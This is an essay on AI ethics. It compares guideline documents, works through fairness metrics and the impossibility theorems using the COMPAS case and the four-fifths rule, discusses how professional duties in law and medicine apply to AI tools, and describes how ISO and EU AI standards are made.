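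Definitions of fairness varied just as much. *Worldwide AI ethics* contrasts a paper by the Internet Society, which links fairness to AI that "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", with principles from New Zealand's AI Forum, under which fair systems "do not unjustly harm" people. Suppose an online bank's loan program serves only people with a smartphone and a long credit history. The bank arguably does no unjust harm by not serving everyone else, so it may meet the AI Forum's definition, but it doesn't meet the Internet Society's until it finds a way to lend to them.

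Privacy can even lead to opposite rules. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) give an example in an earlier version of their survey, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, drawn from Jessica Fjeld and colleagues' study of 36 documents. They read a Chinese white paper of 2018 as allowing AI to gather more information about people than those people had consented to, and an Indian discussion paper as calling for a mass public education campaign so that people could give meaningful consent. A developer could reuse customers' data without asking them under the first document but not under the second.

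In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) point out that the lists might look similar because of a deep consensus, or only because the groups had read the same papers. They also note that nearly everybody can accept a phrase like "social good" because it commits people to so little. About 98 per cent of the documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* create no legal obligation, which also makes them easy to sign.

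The surveys also cover some countries far better than others. American and British organisations issued 40 per cent of the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and no African or South American country issued any. *Worldwide AI ethics* found one African document among its 200. This partly reflects where the researchers looked and which languages they could read. Seventeen African states already had laws on privacy and data protection, but these did not count as AI guidelines.

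### Labour standards

Guidelines can also leave out rules that people in another field have spent decades negotiating. In October 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, published a working paper on this omission by two of its staff, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan. The paper cites a review of 245 AI ethics guidelines, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). More than 60 per cent of the guidelines discuss work, but fewer than 20 per cent mention the ILO or its standards, so at least 98 discuss work without mentioning either.

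The figures come from *Governing AI in the World of Work*, which Samaan wrote with other colleagues. They used language models to sort the documents and find the passages about work. The review found that slightly more guidelines refer implicitly to the ILO's fundamental principles and rights, so leaving out the ILO's name doesn't amount to rejecting its standards.

The working paper finds no "clear ethical equivalent" to collective bargaining in AI ethics. Most AI principles protect individuals. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to set each worker's hourly target. A manager who thinks respect for workers means respect for individuals will explain each worker's target to her and let her appeal it. A union official may think respect requires the company to negotiate the formula before using it. Individual appeals don't meet that requirement, because a successful appeal changes one worker's target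 but not the formula.

Agustí-Panareda and Samaan work for the ILO, so they have a reason to want its standards cited more often. But the five principles they examined (the four from medical ethics, plus explicability) do leave out bargaining, and on most readings a company could satisfy all five without ever meeting a union.

### Preferences in four countries

People who understand a principle in the same way may still care about it to different degrees. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined dealing with AI in one of three settings (medical treatment, a loan application or education), then made eleven choices between two AI systems, each labelled with four of Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles. This method reveals more than asking people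 whether they approve of fairness, since almost everyone would say yes.

Across the whole sample, participants gave the most weight to privacy, followed by justice and fairness and then transparency, and the least to sustainability and solidarity. The order varied by setting. Justice and fairness came first for loans, and non-maleficence carried more weight in medicine than elsewhere. The order also varied by country, with Chinese participants putting justice and fairness first and giving privacy about a fifth of the weight that Australians did. Two companies could therefore adopt the same list of principles, consult their own customers about priorities, and write different rules for the same product.

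The preferences were mild, however. Carroll and colleagues estimate that people would choose a system labelled with privacy over an otherwise identical one labelled with solidarity only about 56 per cent of the time. For 47 per cent of participants, the labels made almost no difference, apart from a slight preference for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to look after ethics, but people who clicked through the choices without much thought would produce nearly the same pattern. The differences between countries may not be wholly cultural, because the Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans.

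Carroll and colleagues want to give companies a commercial reason to build ethical systems, without relying on moral theory. Their results could provide that reason, but they can't establish what companies owe people. A patient in Chengdu whose medical records leak has grounds for complaint even if her neighbours would have largely ignored a privacy label.

### Three measures of fairness

People can also agree that fairness comes first, use the same data, and still reach conflicting rules because they measure fairness differently. Suppose an employer uses a program to shortlist job applicants, and 1,000 people apply from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 500 applicants would do the job well, but in group B only 200 would, because most of its applicants went to schools that taught less mathematics. The share of suitable applicants in a group is its base rate, which is 50 per cent for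 group A and 20 per cent for group B.

The employer could use any of these measures:

- **Equal selection rates.** The program shortlists the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates.** The program makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Its false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it shortlists, and its false-negative rate is the share of suitable people whom it rejects.
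- **Equal predictive value.** Among the people on the shortlist, the same share of each group is suitable.

Equal selection rates keep a group from being shut out, and equal error rates give equally suitable people the same chance. Equal predictive value gives a manager no reason to trust shortlisted people from one group less than those from the other.

Now suppose that the program shortlists 80 per cent of the suitable people in each group, and that 80 per cent of the people it shortlists are suitable.

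| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people shortlisted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The two groups have the same predictive values and the same false-negative rates, but an unsuitable person from group A is four times as likely to reach the shortlist as one from group B.

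Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that produces this gap. If *p* is a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The suitable people on the shortlist make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every four of them, the program also shortlists one unsuitable person, a ratio of (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the share by this ratio and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that is unsuitable, gives the false-positive rate. When PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ, and it is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. Group A's false-positive rate must therefore be four times group B's.

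It follows that if two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal predictive value can't also have equal error rates of both kinds. (The formula allows an exception for a tool that never selects an unsuitable person, since both false-positive rates are then zero.)

The employer can fix any one of these measures, but doing so makes another worse. It could equalise selection rates by keeping only 200 of group A's 500 shortlisted people, chosen by lot. Or it could equalise error rates by letting through 20 per cent of group B's unsuitable applicants, as it already does in group A.

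| Policy | Selection rate (A, B) | False-negative rate (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Predictive value (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original program | 50%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal selection rates | 20%, 20% | 68%, 20% | 8%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal error rates | 50%, 32% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |

Under equal selection rates, 240 more suitable people from group A lose their place on the shortlist. Under equal error rates, half of group B's shortlist is unsuitable, and a manager who notices may start to distrust the other half.

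### The COMPAS dispute

In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, but in a criminal court it can lead to someone losing their freedom. American courts have used a program called COMPAS, made by Northpointe, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Chouldechova recounts that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk only about half as often as white defendants.

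Northpointe replied that COMPAS had equal predictive value, so a high-risk rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica argued that the right test was calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS passed that test too, at least approximately. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and both had their figures broadly right.

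Chouldechova reanalysed data on 6,150 of the defendants. 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. With those base rates, her formula implies that a tool with equal predictive value and equal false-negative rates would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Some critics blamed the gap on ProPublica's cutoff, which counted every score above 4 as high-risk, but a large gap remained when Chouldechova raised the cutoff to 7.

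She also calculated how much extra prison time such a gap could cause. Suppose a low-risk rating leads to 6 months in prison and a high-risk rating to 18. If the false-positive rates are 20 per cent and 5 per cent, as in the hiring example, then people in the first group who would not have reoffended spend on average 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 months longer in prison than people in the second group who would not have reoffended either.

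The base rates are also open to question, because such studies usually count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest 90 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The records then show base rates of 36 per cent and 24 per cent, although the true rate in both groups is 40 per cent. A tool with equal predictive value for arrests would normally have unequal predictive value for crimes, and Northpointe's defence would be much weaker. Comparing COMPAS scores with arrest records cannot show how far this happened in Broward County, because the answer depends on policing.

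### The impossibility theorem

Many tools give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They call people "positive" if they have the property that the tool is meant to predict, such as going on to reoffend, and consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent are positive, and likewise for every other score.
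- **Balance for the positive class.** Positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Negative people have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of positive people and *y* that of negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so

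*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. With base rates of 50 per cent and 20 per cent, *y* would have to equal both 1 − *x* and (1 − *x*)/4. Both can hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of judges, so replacing the software with people doesn't help.

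Fair decisions may still be possible, because fairness may not require all of these conditions. For example, doctors test far more women than men for breast cancer, and nobody thinks they owe men an equal selection rate. Someone could argue that fairness doesn't require equal error rates either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the tool has the correct probability for every set of facts about a person and doesn't separately factor in the person's group. If even that tool has unequal average scores, the inequality may come from the facts about the groups, and whoever built the tool may have wronged nobody.

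The reply is that people who would not have reoffended "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. They are harmed because other people who resemble them on paper did reoffend. This reply seems strong in a criminal court, where the harm is time in prison. It is much weaker in the hiring example, where the false positives are people who got an interview they weren't suited for, and suitable people had the same chance of an interview in both groups.

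### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have long checked hiring by comparing selection rates. Under guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978, there is generally evidence of adverse impact if any race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, which is below 0.8, so the employer may have to justify its procedure. If it hired 40 women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and it would pass.

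The rule is only a screening test for discrimination. An employer that fails it can still defend itself by showing that its procedure measures what the job requires, and one that passes can still lose if other evidence is strong enough.

No moral theory implies a threshold of exactly four-fifths. Hiring 39 women instead of 40 hardly seems enough to make an employer unfair. The result can also depend on whether we count successes or failures. If 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which is above the threshold, yet women fail five times as often. The ratio alone also doesn't show whether a difference is due to chance. Hiring 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women gives a ratio of 0.6, which is below the threshold but could easily be luck. Hiring 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women gives 0.82, which is above the threshold, though the difference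 is almost certainly not luck.

The threshold is a convention, much like a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. A limit of 58 might have been just as good, but drivers and police need to know which number applies. Regulators who oversee a great many employers similarly need a way to choose which ones to examine, and employers benefit from being able to check themselves in advance. (New York City's hiring-audit law makes employers publish a similar ratio without setting a threshold.)

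Conventions can also be repealed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring. The description fits the guidelines of 1978. If the commission rescinds them, employers will lose a familiar test, but their moral obligations to applicants will not change.

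The shortlisting program in the earlier example fails the test badly, with a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To pass without shortlisting fewer people from group A, the employer would have to shortlist 400 from group B. Since only 200 people in group B are suitable, at least half of those 400 would be unsuitable. An employer who wants equal predictive value will object to that, and so may the applicants who would be hired into a job they can't do.

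### Working on the tension

Whittlestone and colleagues propose that AI ethicists spend less effort on lists of principles and more on the tensions between them. By a tension they mean any conflict between important values or goals where achieving one appears to require giving up another. One of their examples is a collaboration between Google DeepMind and London's Royal Free Hospital, where the wish to diagnose kidney injuries earlier conflicted with patients' privacy. Another comes from a British parliamentary committee, which held that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a diagnostic program that is more accurate than doctors but can't fully explain its decisions, and some patients might die as a result.

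They give four reasons for studying tensions. It brings principles closer to actual cases without tying ethicists to the details of any one case. It exposes disagreements about values that a shared word like "fairness" hides. It also shows where a new method might achieve more of both conflicting goals, and where people lack evidence or clear definitions.

Once a tension has been named, somebody may still have to decide which value weighs more. But Whittlestone and colleagues also distinguish strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of the other, from conflicts that depend on current technology or social conditions. This distinction is useful for fairness because the theorem applies only while predictions are imperfect and base rates differ, and people can sometimes change both. If the employer offered applicants a free mathematics course, and it made 300 more people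 in group B suitable, the base rates would be equal and the measures would no longer have to conflict. A trial day at work might also predict performance better than a program that reads application forms.

Where the conflict remains, an applied ethicist can ask who suffers from each kind of mistake, which depends on how people use the prediction. Chouldechova notes that some American officials use risk scores to decide which offenders should get extra help. If a high score leads to help finding work, a false positive wastes some money, and unequal false-positive rates matter much less than when the same score leads to a longer sentence.

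A statistician can also reveal moral judgements that look like technical settings. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. A court that wanted only to minimise the total cost would treat anyone with more than a 28 per cent chance of reoffending as high-risk if it used the figure of 2.6, and anyone with more than about a 6 per cent chance if it used 15. The choice between these figures affects far more people than most refinements to the software, and it depends on how bad it is to imprison someone who would have done no harm. A statistician can calculate the threshold once someone has made that judgement, but has no special authority to make it.

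Finally, the ethicist can question whether anyone needs the prediction. The employer uses a shortlist because it can't interview 2,000 people. If it could afford to give all of them a trial day, it could drop the program and judge each applicant by their work that day.

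## Do different professions need different rules for AI?

An employer can decide alone to replace a program that shortlists job applicants with a trial day, but a doctor or lawyer who uses AI has to answer to a profession, which has its own code and often a body that can take away a member's licence. Some duties in these codes differ from everyone else's. A lawyer who learns that her client committed a burglary last year must normally keep it to herself, though many people would expect a neighbour who knew to tell the police. Whether AI needs separate rules for each profession depends partly on where such duties come from.

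### Three accounts of professional duties

Beauchamp distinguishes three answers. One is the internal account, on which duties come from the practice itself. MacIntyre holds that people can achieve some goods only by taking part in a practice and meeting its standards of excellence. Howard Brody and Frank Miller apply this to medicine, where doctors accept certain core values as they train, and those values create some of their duties.

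The main objection is that a practice can have bad standards, or none. In the late 1960s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman published a book on the ethics of social research just as several scandals revealed that researchers had deceived their subjects and kept data that identified them. Their profession had no adequate standards for judging this. Brody and Miller accept that each generation must rebuild the core of medical morality under the influence of its society's values. Beauchamp agrees, but thinks this concession defeats their position, because the correction then comes from outside medicine. An internalist could reply that medicine has its own reason to reform, since patients who fear doctors stay away. That reply works less well for the psychologists, whose deception often produced better data.

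On the external account, the content of a profession's rules comes from public opinion, law, religion or moral theory, such as Clouser and Gert's single unified theory. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and Beauchamp objects that they built their theories to explain morality, not to write codes of conduct. Someone who knows that harming people is wrong still doesn't know whether one lawyer may act for both the buyer and the seller of a house.

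The mixed account combines the two. Society lets a profession practise if its members meet society's standards. In H. Tristram Engelhardt's version, people who lack shared moral premises can't settle moral disputes by argument, so a profession's standards ultimately rest on those of a particular community, such as Orthodox Jews or Roman Catholics. Beauchamp's main objection is that nobody could then criticise another community's medicine or appeal to universal human rights. He adds that doctors worldwide share goals such as healing and relieving pain.

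These objections apply to Engelhardt's scepticism more than to the mixed view. Someone can hold that a practice supplies the details of a duty, and that general morality can override those details, without thinking that morality applies only within a community. If that is right, AI rules should vary with the work each profession does but be consistent where they protect the same interest.

### Models with several professions

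Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected this question. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values, mostly assumes one general set of values. Meanwhile people ask models for legal advice, medical advice and translations, often in cases where they would never have hired a professional. Somebody who consults a lawyer, a doctor and a translator meets three people with three kinds of training, but a chatbot user gets all three services from one model. (The "general" values are less general than they look, since beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice reached AI ethics from medicine.)

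In one framework, four things together determine what a model does. Suppose a user asks the model to translate a speech that incites hatred of women.

- **Professional ethics.** Translators disagree among themselves. Some put faithfulness to the original first, while others give priority to the client's purpose or to long-term cooperation between cultures.
- **General ethics.** People also disagree about how to rank free speech against preventing harm.
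- **The situation.** The user may be a journalist exposing the speaker or a campaigner spreading his message. The profession affects which facts count: a doctor needs to know about a patient's parents, and an immigration lawyer about the terms of a visa.
- **The relationship between the two kinds of ethics.** General ethics may always prevail, or professional ethics may, or the model may look for a compromise.

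Scholars have not settled how professional ethics and general ethics are related. Asscher and Musolesi write that the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman and the medical ethicist Benjamin Freedman share the prevalent view that one ranks above the other. But Chesterman puts general ethics first, while Freedman says that professional morality ranks professional values higher. A translator who followed Chesterman might refuse to translate the speech, while one who took Freedman's ranking as a rule would translate it.

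The paper borrows the idea of reflective equilibrium to reach the compromise. Developers, or the training process, adjust the model's conduct step by step until the competing demands conflict as little as possible. This should be easier when the professional ethic already includes general concerns, as the ideal of cooperation between cultures does. The paper also borrows Rawls's idea of lexical priority, under which a higher principle must be fully satisfied before a lower one counts. The two ideas are hard to combine. If faithfulness has lexical priority over preventing harm, the model must translate every insult, which leaves no room for compromise.

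### Finding a model's threshold

Asscher and Musolesi propose testing where a model strikes the balance by giving it a series of nearly identical cases. For example, in the first case a man tells a model acting as his legal adviser that he hates his former business partner. In the second he says he may hurt the partner some day, in the third he has bought a gun, and in the fourth he is driving to the partner's house. The tester looks for the point at which the model breaks confidence.

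The tester then compares the model with a benchmark using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model chooses each option with probability *p* and the benchmark with probability *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the options, which is zero when the two match. Suppose the benchmark is to warn somebody nine times in ten in the fourth version. A model that warns half the time has a divergence of 0.51, one that warns 80 per cent of the time has 0.04, and one that warns 99 per cent of the time has 0.07. The last two scores are similar, but the 80 per cent model warns too rarely, which can harm the partner, while the 99 per cent model warns too often, which can harm the client. The tester therefore has to check the direction of the error as well as its size.

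To move the threshold, a developer could retrain the model with the reward

*R*(total) = α*R*(prof) − β*D*(π‖π(ref)).

Here *R*(prof) rewards the desired professional conduct, and *D* is the divergence of the retrained model π from the existing one, π(ref). A larger α pushes the model harder towards the new threshold, and a larger β keeps it closer to its old behaviour. Neither number determines where the threshold should be. The paper acknowledges that choosing the benchmark is partly subjective. It proposes the test but reports no results.

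The test also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of ethics. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules for lawyers, which most state courts have adopted in some form. Rule 1.6, reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a committee on lawyers' conduct, permits a lawyer to reveal what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". A model that warns the partner in the fourth version may therefore be following legal ethics, not overriding it. A better test would use a case where the two conflict. For example, a client might confess to an old crime for which an innocent man is in prison, and the Model Rules contain no clear exception that would let the lawyer reveal it.

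### From professional duty to AI rule

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to a client's case. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied this duty to generative AI. Some AI tools learn from what people type, so one client's confidential information could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering information relating to the case into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

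State rules have since added detail. Advisory guidelines adopted by Rhode Island's highest court in June 2026 advise lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and find out whether it keeps what they enter, who can see it and whether the company must report a breach. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would expand the meaning of "reveal" to include exposing information to an AI tool where this creates a substantial risk that it will be used in a way that conflicts with the lawyer's duty. By Richardson's strict test, this is not quite a specification of "do not reveal", because a lawyer could take a small risk and comply with the new wording, yet the secret could still leak.

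The Alabama State Bar has taken the view that lawyers' existing duties are enough for AI. Its Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how those duties apply to generative AI and agents but creates no new ones, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

In medicine, the relevant duty is informed consent, which lets patients decide what happens to them. In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) used it as the basis for a principle for AI, that people should understand the role AI systems play in their care. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies this principle to large multimodal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data. At the time, some American health systems were testing a model that read patients' messages and records and drafted the doctor's replies.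 WHO holds that patients should know when AI is helping with a response or producing one that resembles a clinician's. It acknowledges that patients may be unable to refuse the use of AI, for instance if their clinic no longer works without it.

Scholarly publishing bases its rules for AI authorship on accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, counts someone as an author only if, among other things, they agree to answer for the work. In 2023 it concluded that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors in all fields, took the same position that year and added that software can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. WHO's list of risks from using AI in research includes the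 impossibility of holding algorithms accountable, as well as invented references and damage to peer review.

In publishing, too, the medical editors tell reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential, which may rule out uploading them to AI tools. A lawyer with a client's file and a reviewer with an unpublished paper thus face nearly the same rule, as the mixed account would predict, because both hold material entrusted to them for a limited purpose.

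### Must a professional disclose having used AI?

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a letter about a client's options, a doctor asks for a message about a patient's blood test, and a scientist asks for the discussion section of a paper. Each of them checks the draft carefully, corrects it and approves it.

| | Lawyer | Doctor | Scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should know? | The client | The patient | The editor and readers |
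| When? | If the client asks, or if the lawyer enters client information (Rhode Island) | Whenever AI helps with a response (WHO) | When submitting the paper (medical editors) |
| Does careful checking remove the duty? | No exception for it | Not for WHO, but yes under a California law | No |
| What can that person do about it? | Object, or change lawyers | Often very little | Question the methods, or reject the paper |

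Under Rhode Island's guidelines, lawyers need not disclose every use of AI. They should consider how important the tool is to the task and whether knowing about it would affect the client's confidence in the work. But they must disclose it when the client asks or when they enter client information. Drafting even a letter about a client's case usually requires entering such information, so the exception covers much of the work that clients care about. Formal Opinion 512 likewise makes disclosure depend on the facts, and requires it when a client asks how the lawyer did the work.

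The California law, in force since 2025, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages that contain clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt, so our doctor could send hers without a label once she has reviewed it. The scientist must declare that he used AI however well he checked his draft, and the medical editors ask him to do so in both the cover letter and the paper.

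### Purpose, accident and self-interest

Some of this difference comes from the work itself. A patient mainly needs a message to be correct and someone to be responsible for it, and a doctor's review can provide both. Readers of a scientific paper need to know how the authors reached their results so that others can check or repeat the work, and the authors' own checking can't replace that. Authors also get credit for a paper, so readers have an interest in knowing who wrote it. These reasons for disclosure are weaker when AI only corrects grammar, and the publisher Springer Nature doesn't require authors to disclose AI-assisted copy editing.

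Disclosure also helps people more when they can refuse the tool. A client who is told about it can forbid it or go elsewhere. If a clinic offers no alternative, telling a patient only warns her, although she may then read the message more carefully or ask to speak to someone.

Differences between American states are harder to justify by purpose, since a client in Providence has the same secrets to protect as one in San Diego. The contrast between the legal and medical documents is also partly an accident of who wrote them. American courts and bar associations write rules for individual lawyers, while WHO writes mainly to help its member states. WHO also addresses companies that develop AI, but many of its recommendations are for governments, which have the main responsibility for setting standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024). Its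 text therefore deals at length with regulators, impact assessments and data protection laws, where a lawyers' code deals with what to tell a client. A national medical association might have written something closer to Rhode Island's guidelines.

Self-protection may explain why California revised its proposed AI rules for lawyers. The first draft, from March 2026, required lawyers to tell clients enough to make an informed decision whenever AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the cost or manner of the work. After public comments, the State Bar of California replaced this with a duty to keep clients reasonably informed that "includes evaluation" of what the lawyer ought to communicate about AI. It also changed the test for the risk of revealing a secret from "material" to "substantial", which Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback*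 (2026) describes as a higher threshold for confidentiality violations. Both changes make the rules easier for lawyers to follow, and lawyers have more reason than their clients to comment on such drafts. But the higher threshold can also be defended on other grounds, because almost any online service carries some risk and a rule that covered them all would be useless.

Other rules cost lawyers money. In Rhode Island, a lawyer who bills by the hour and uses AI to finish a two-hour task in one hour may charge for only one hour. She may not bill clients for the tools she uses every day or for learning how to use them, unless a client asked for a particular tool. Lawyers looking after their own interests would be unlikely to choose these rules. But they do give lawyers a motive to keep quiet about using AI, since a client who knows about it may ask why the bill hasn't fallen.

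Disclosing AI use may also become less informative. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* predicts that AI will become part of basic competence, and Rhode Island's guidelines compare it to email, which no lawyer now discloses using. If every lawyer uses AI, a client learns almost nothing from being told that hers did. She would learn more from hearing which company holds her information and whether a person checked the cases cited in her brief.

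### A tenant at midnight

All these rules assume that a professional is present. Suppose a tenant in Providence finds an eviction notice on her door late one evening. She has sublet a room without permission and wants to know whether that matters.

If a tenant asks the chatbot on a law firm's website about a dispute with her landlord, Rhode Island's guidelines treat her as a prospective client. The firm owes her the same duties as if she had walked into the office. Even if she never hires the firm, it may not pass on what she said and normally may not represent her landlord in the dispute. If she types the same words into a general chatbot, no lawyer owes her any duty. She has only whatever protection the company's terms and ordinary law provide, and her landlord may use the same chatbot for advice on evicting her.

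Medicine has a similar gap. The WHO quotes a regulator who thinks a general model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A patient's protection then depends on how the company describes its product rather than how she uses it.

On a strictly internal account, this is right, because neither the model nor the company belongs to the profession. That seems wrong, since the tenant's need for secrecy is the same on either website. Still, a chatbot shouldn't necessarily obey the whole of a lawyers' code. Lawyers avoid acting for both sides partly because secrets might leak and partly because they owe each client loyalty. A chatbot that keeps its conversations separate can give both the tenant and the landlord accurate information about eviction law. But if both ask it to negotiate for them, the problem of loyalty returns.

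WHO suggests that developers could block health questions, or add a clear warning and direct people to proper help. Blocking would hurt people who can't get to a doctor. WHO itself cites an American study of 195 questions from an online forum, in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answer to a doctor's nearly 80 per cent of the time, and models have improved greatly since. WHO also proposes that consumer law could stop models from using phrases such as "I think", which may lead people to attribute human qualities to the models. That might correct a false impression, but it wouldn't give patients anyone to complain to.

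Another possibility is to license the service. According to a working draft for a Colorado Bar Association task force, held among the Colorado Supreme Court's papers, Arizona has licensed legal technology companies and Utah has authorised software-only providers overseen by lawyers. Colorado relies on its general rules against practising law without a licence. Licensing extends the bargain in the mixed account, in which society lets professionals practise in return for duties. It could also protect lawyers from cheaper competitors, and it does little for people who keep taking legal questions to an unlicensed general chatbot.

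Legislators could instead impose a few duties on whoever provides the help. Confidentiality is the strongest candidate, because people need to reveal embarrassing facts to get good advice. Until legislators impose that duty, a chatbot could at least tell the tenant, before she mentions the sublet room, who may read what she writes and that a legal aid lawyer would have to keep it secret.

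## Where do guidelines end and technical standards begin?

A legislator could write a one-sentence law requiring the tenant's chatbot to keep her secrets, but the company behind the chatbot would then need to know what to build, and an inspector would need to know what to look for. Guidelines and technical standards are both meant to provide this detail, often in nearly the same words, and the difference can be a single verb. The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) use "shall" for a requirement, which an organisation must meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" for a recommendation, which it may ignore.

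By this test, some ISO standards are guidelines. ISO published two of the best-known AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and an auditor can refuse to certify a company that doesn't meet them. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives advice on assessing an AI system's effects on people and has no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

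### How a standard is made

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They nominate experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, to write a draft together. The experts aim for consensus, meaning that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point. The national bodies then vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published the ethics standard IEEE 7000, balloted individuals and organisations that had signed up to vote. Approval required 75 per cent of them to vote and 75 per cent of the votes to be in favour.

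In the European Union a standard can have legal effect, so there are more steps. The European Commission described them in a reply to the EU's ombudsman:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend and advise, but they have no vote.
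3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment.
4. The national bodies take a formal vote.
5. The Commission compares the result with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a text is a harmonised standard with full legal effect, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

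JTC 21 fell far behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on its late drafts whenever the enquiry went well. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Someone who spots a moral fault in a draft could therefore persuade the whole committee and still see companies follow the faulty text for years.

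### Standards for organisations and for products

Under a standard for motorcycle helmets, a laboratory drops the helmet on an anvil and measures the shock. ISO/IEC 42001 instead sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Managers must adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and consider the consequences of their systems for individuals and society. They must compare the safeguards they choose with the 38 listed in an annex and justify leaving any out. They must also audit their own work and correct what goes wrong. A certificate shows that a company does these things, but not that its hiring program, for example, rejects fewer than one in ten suitable applicants.

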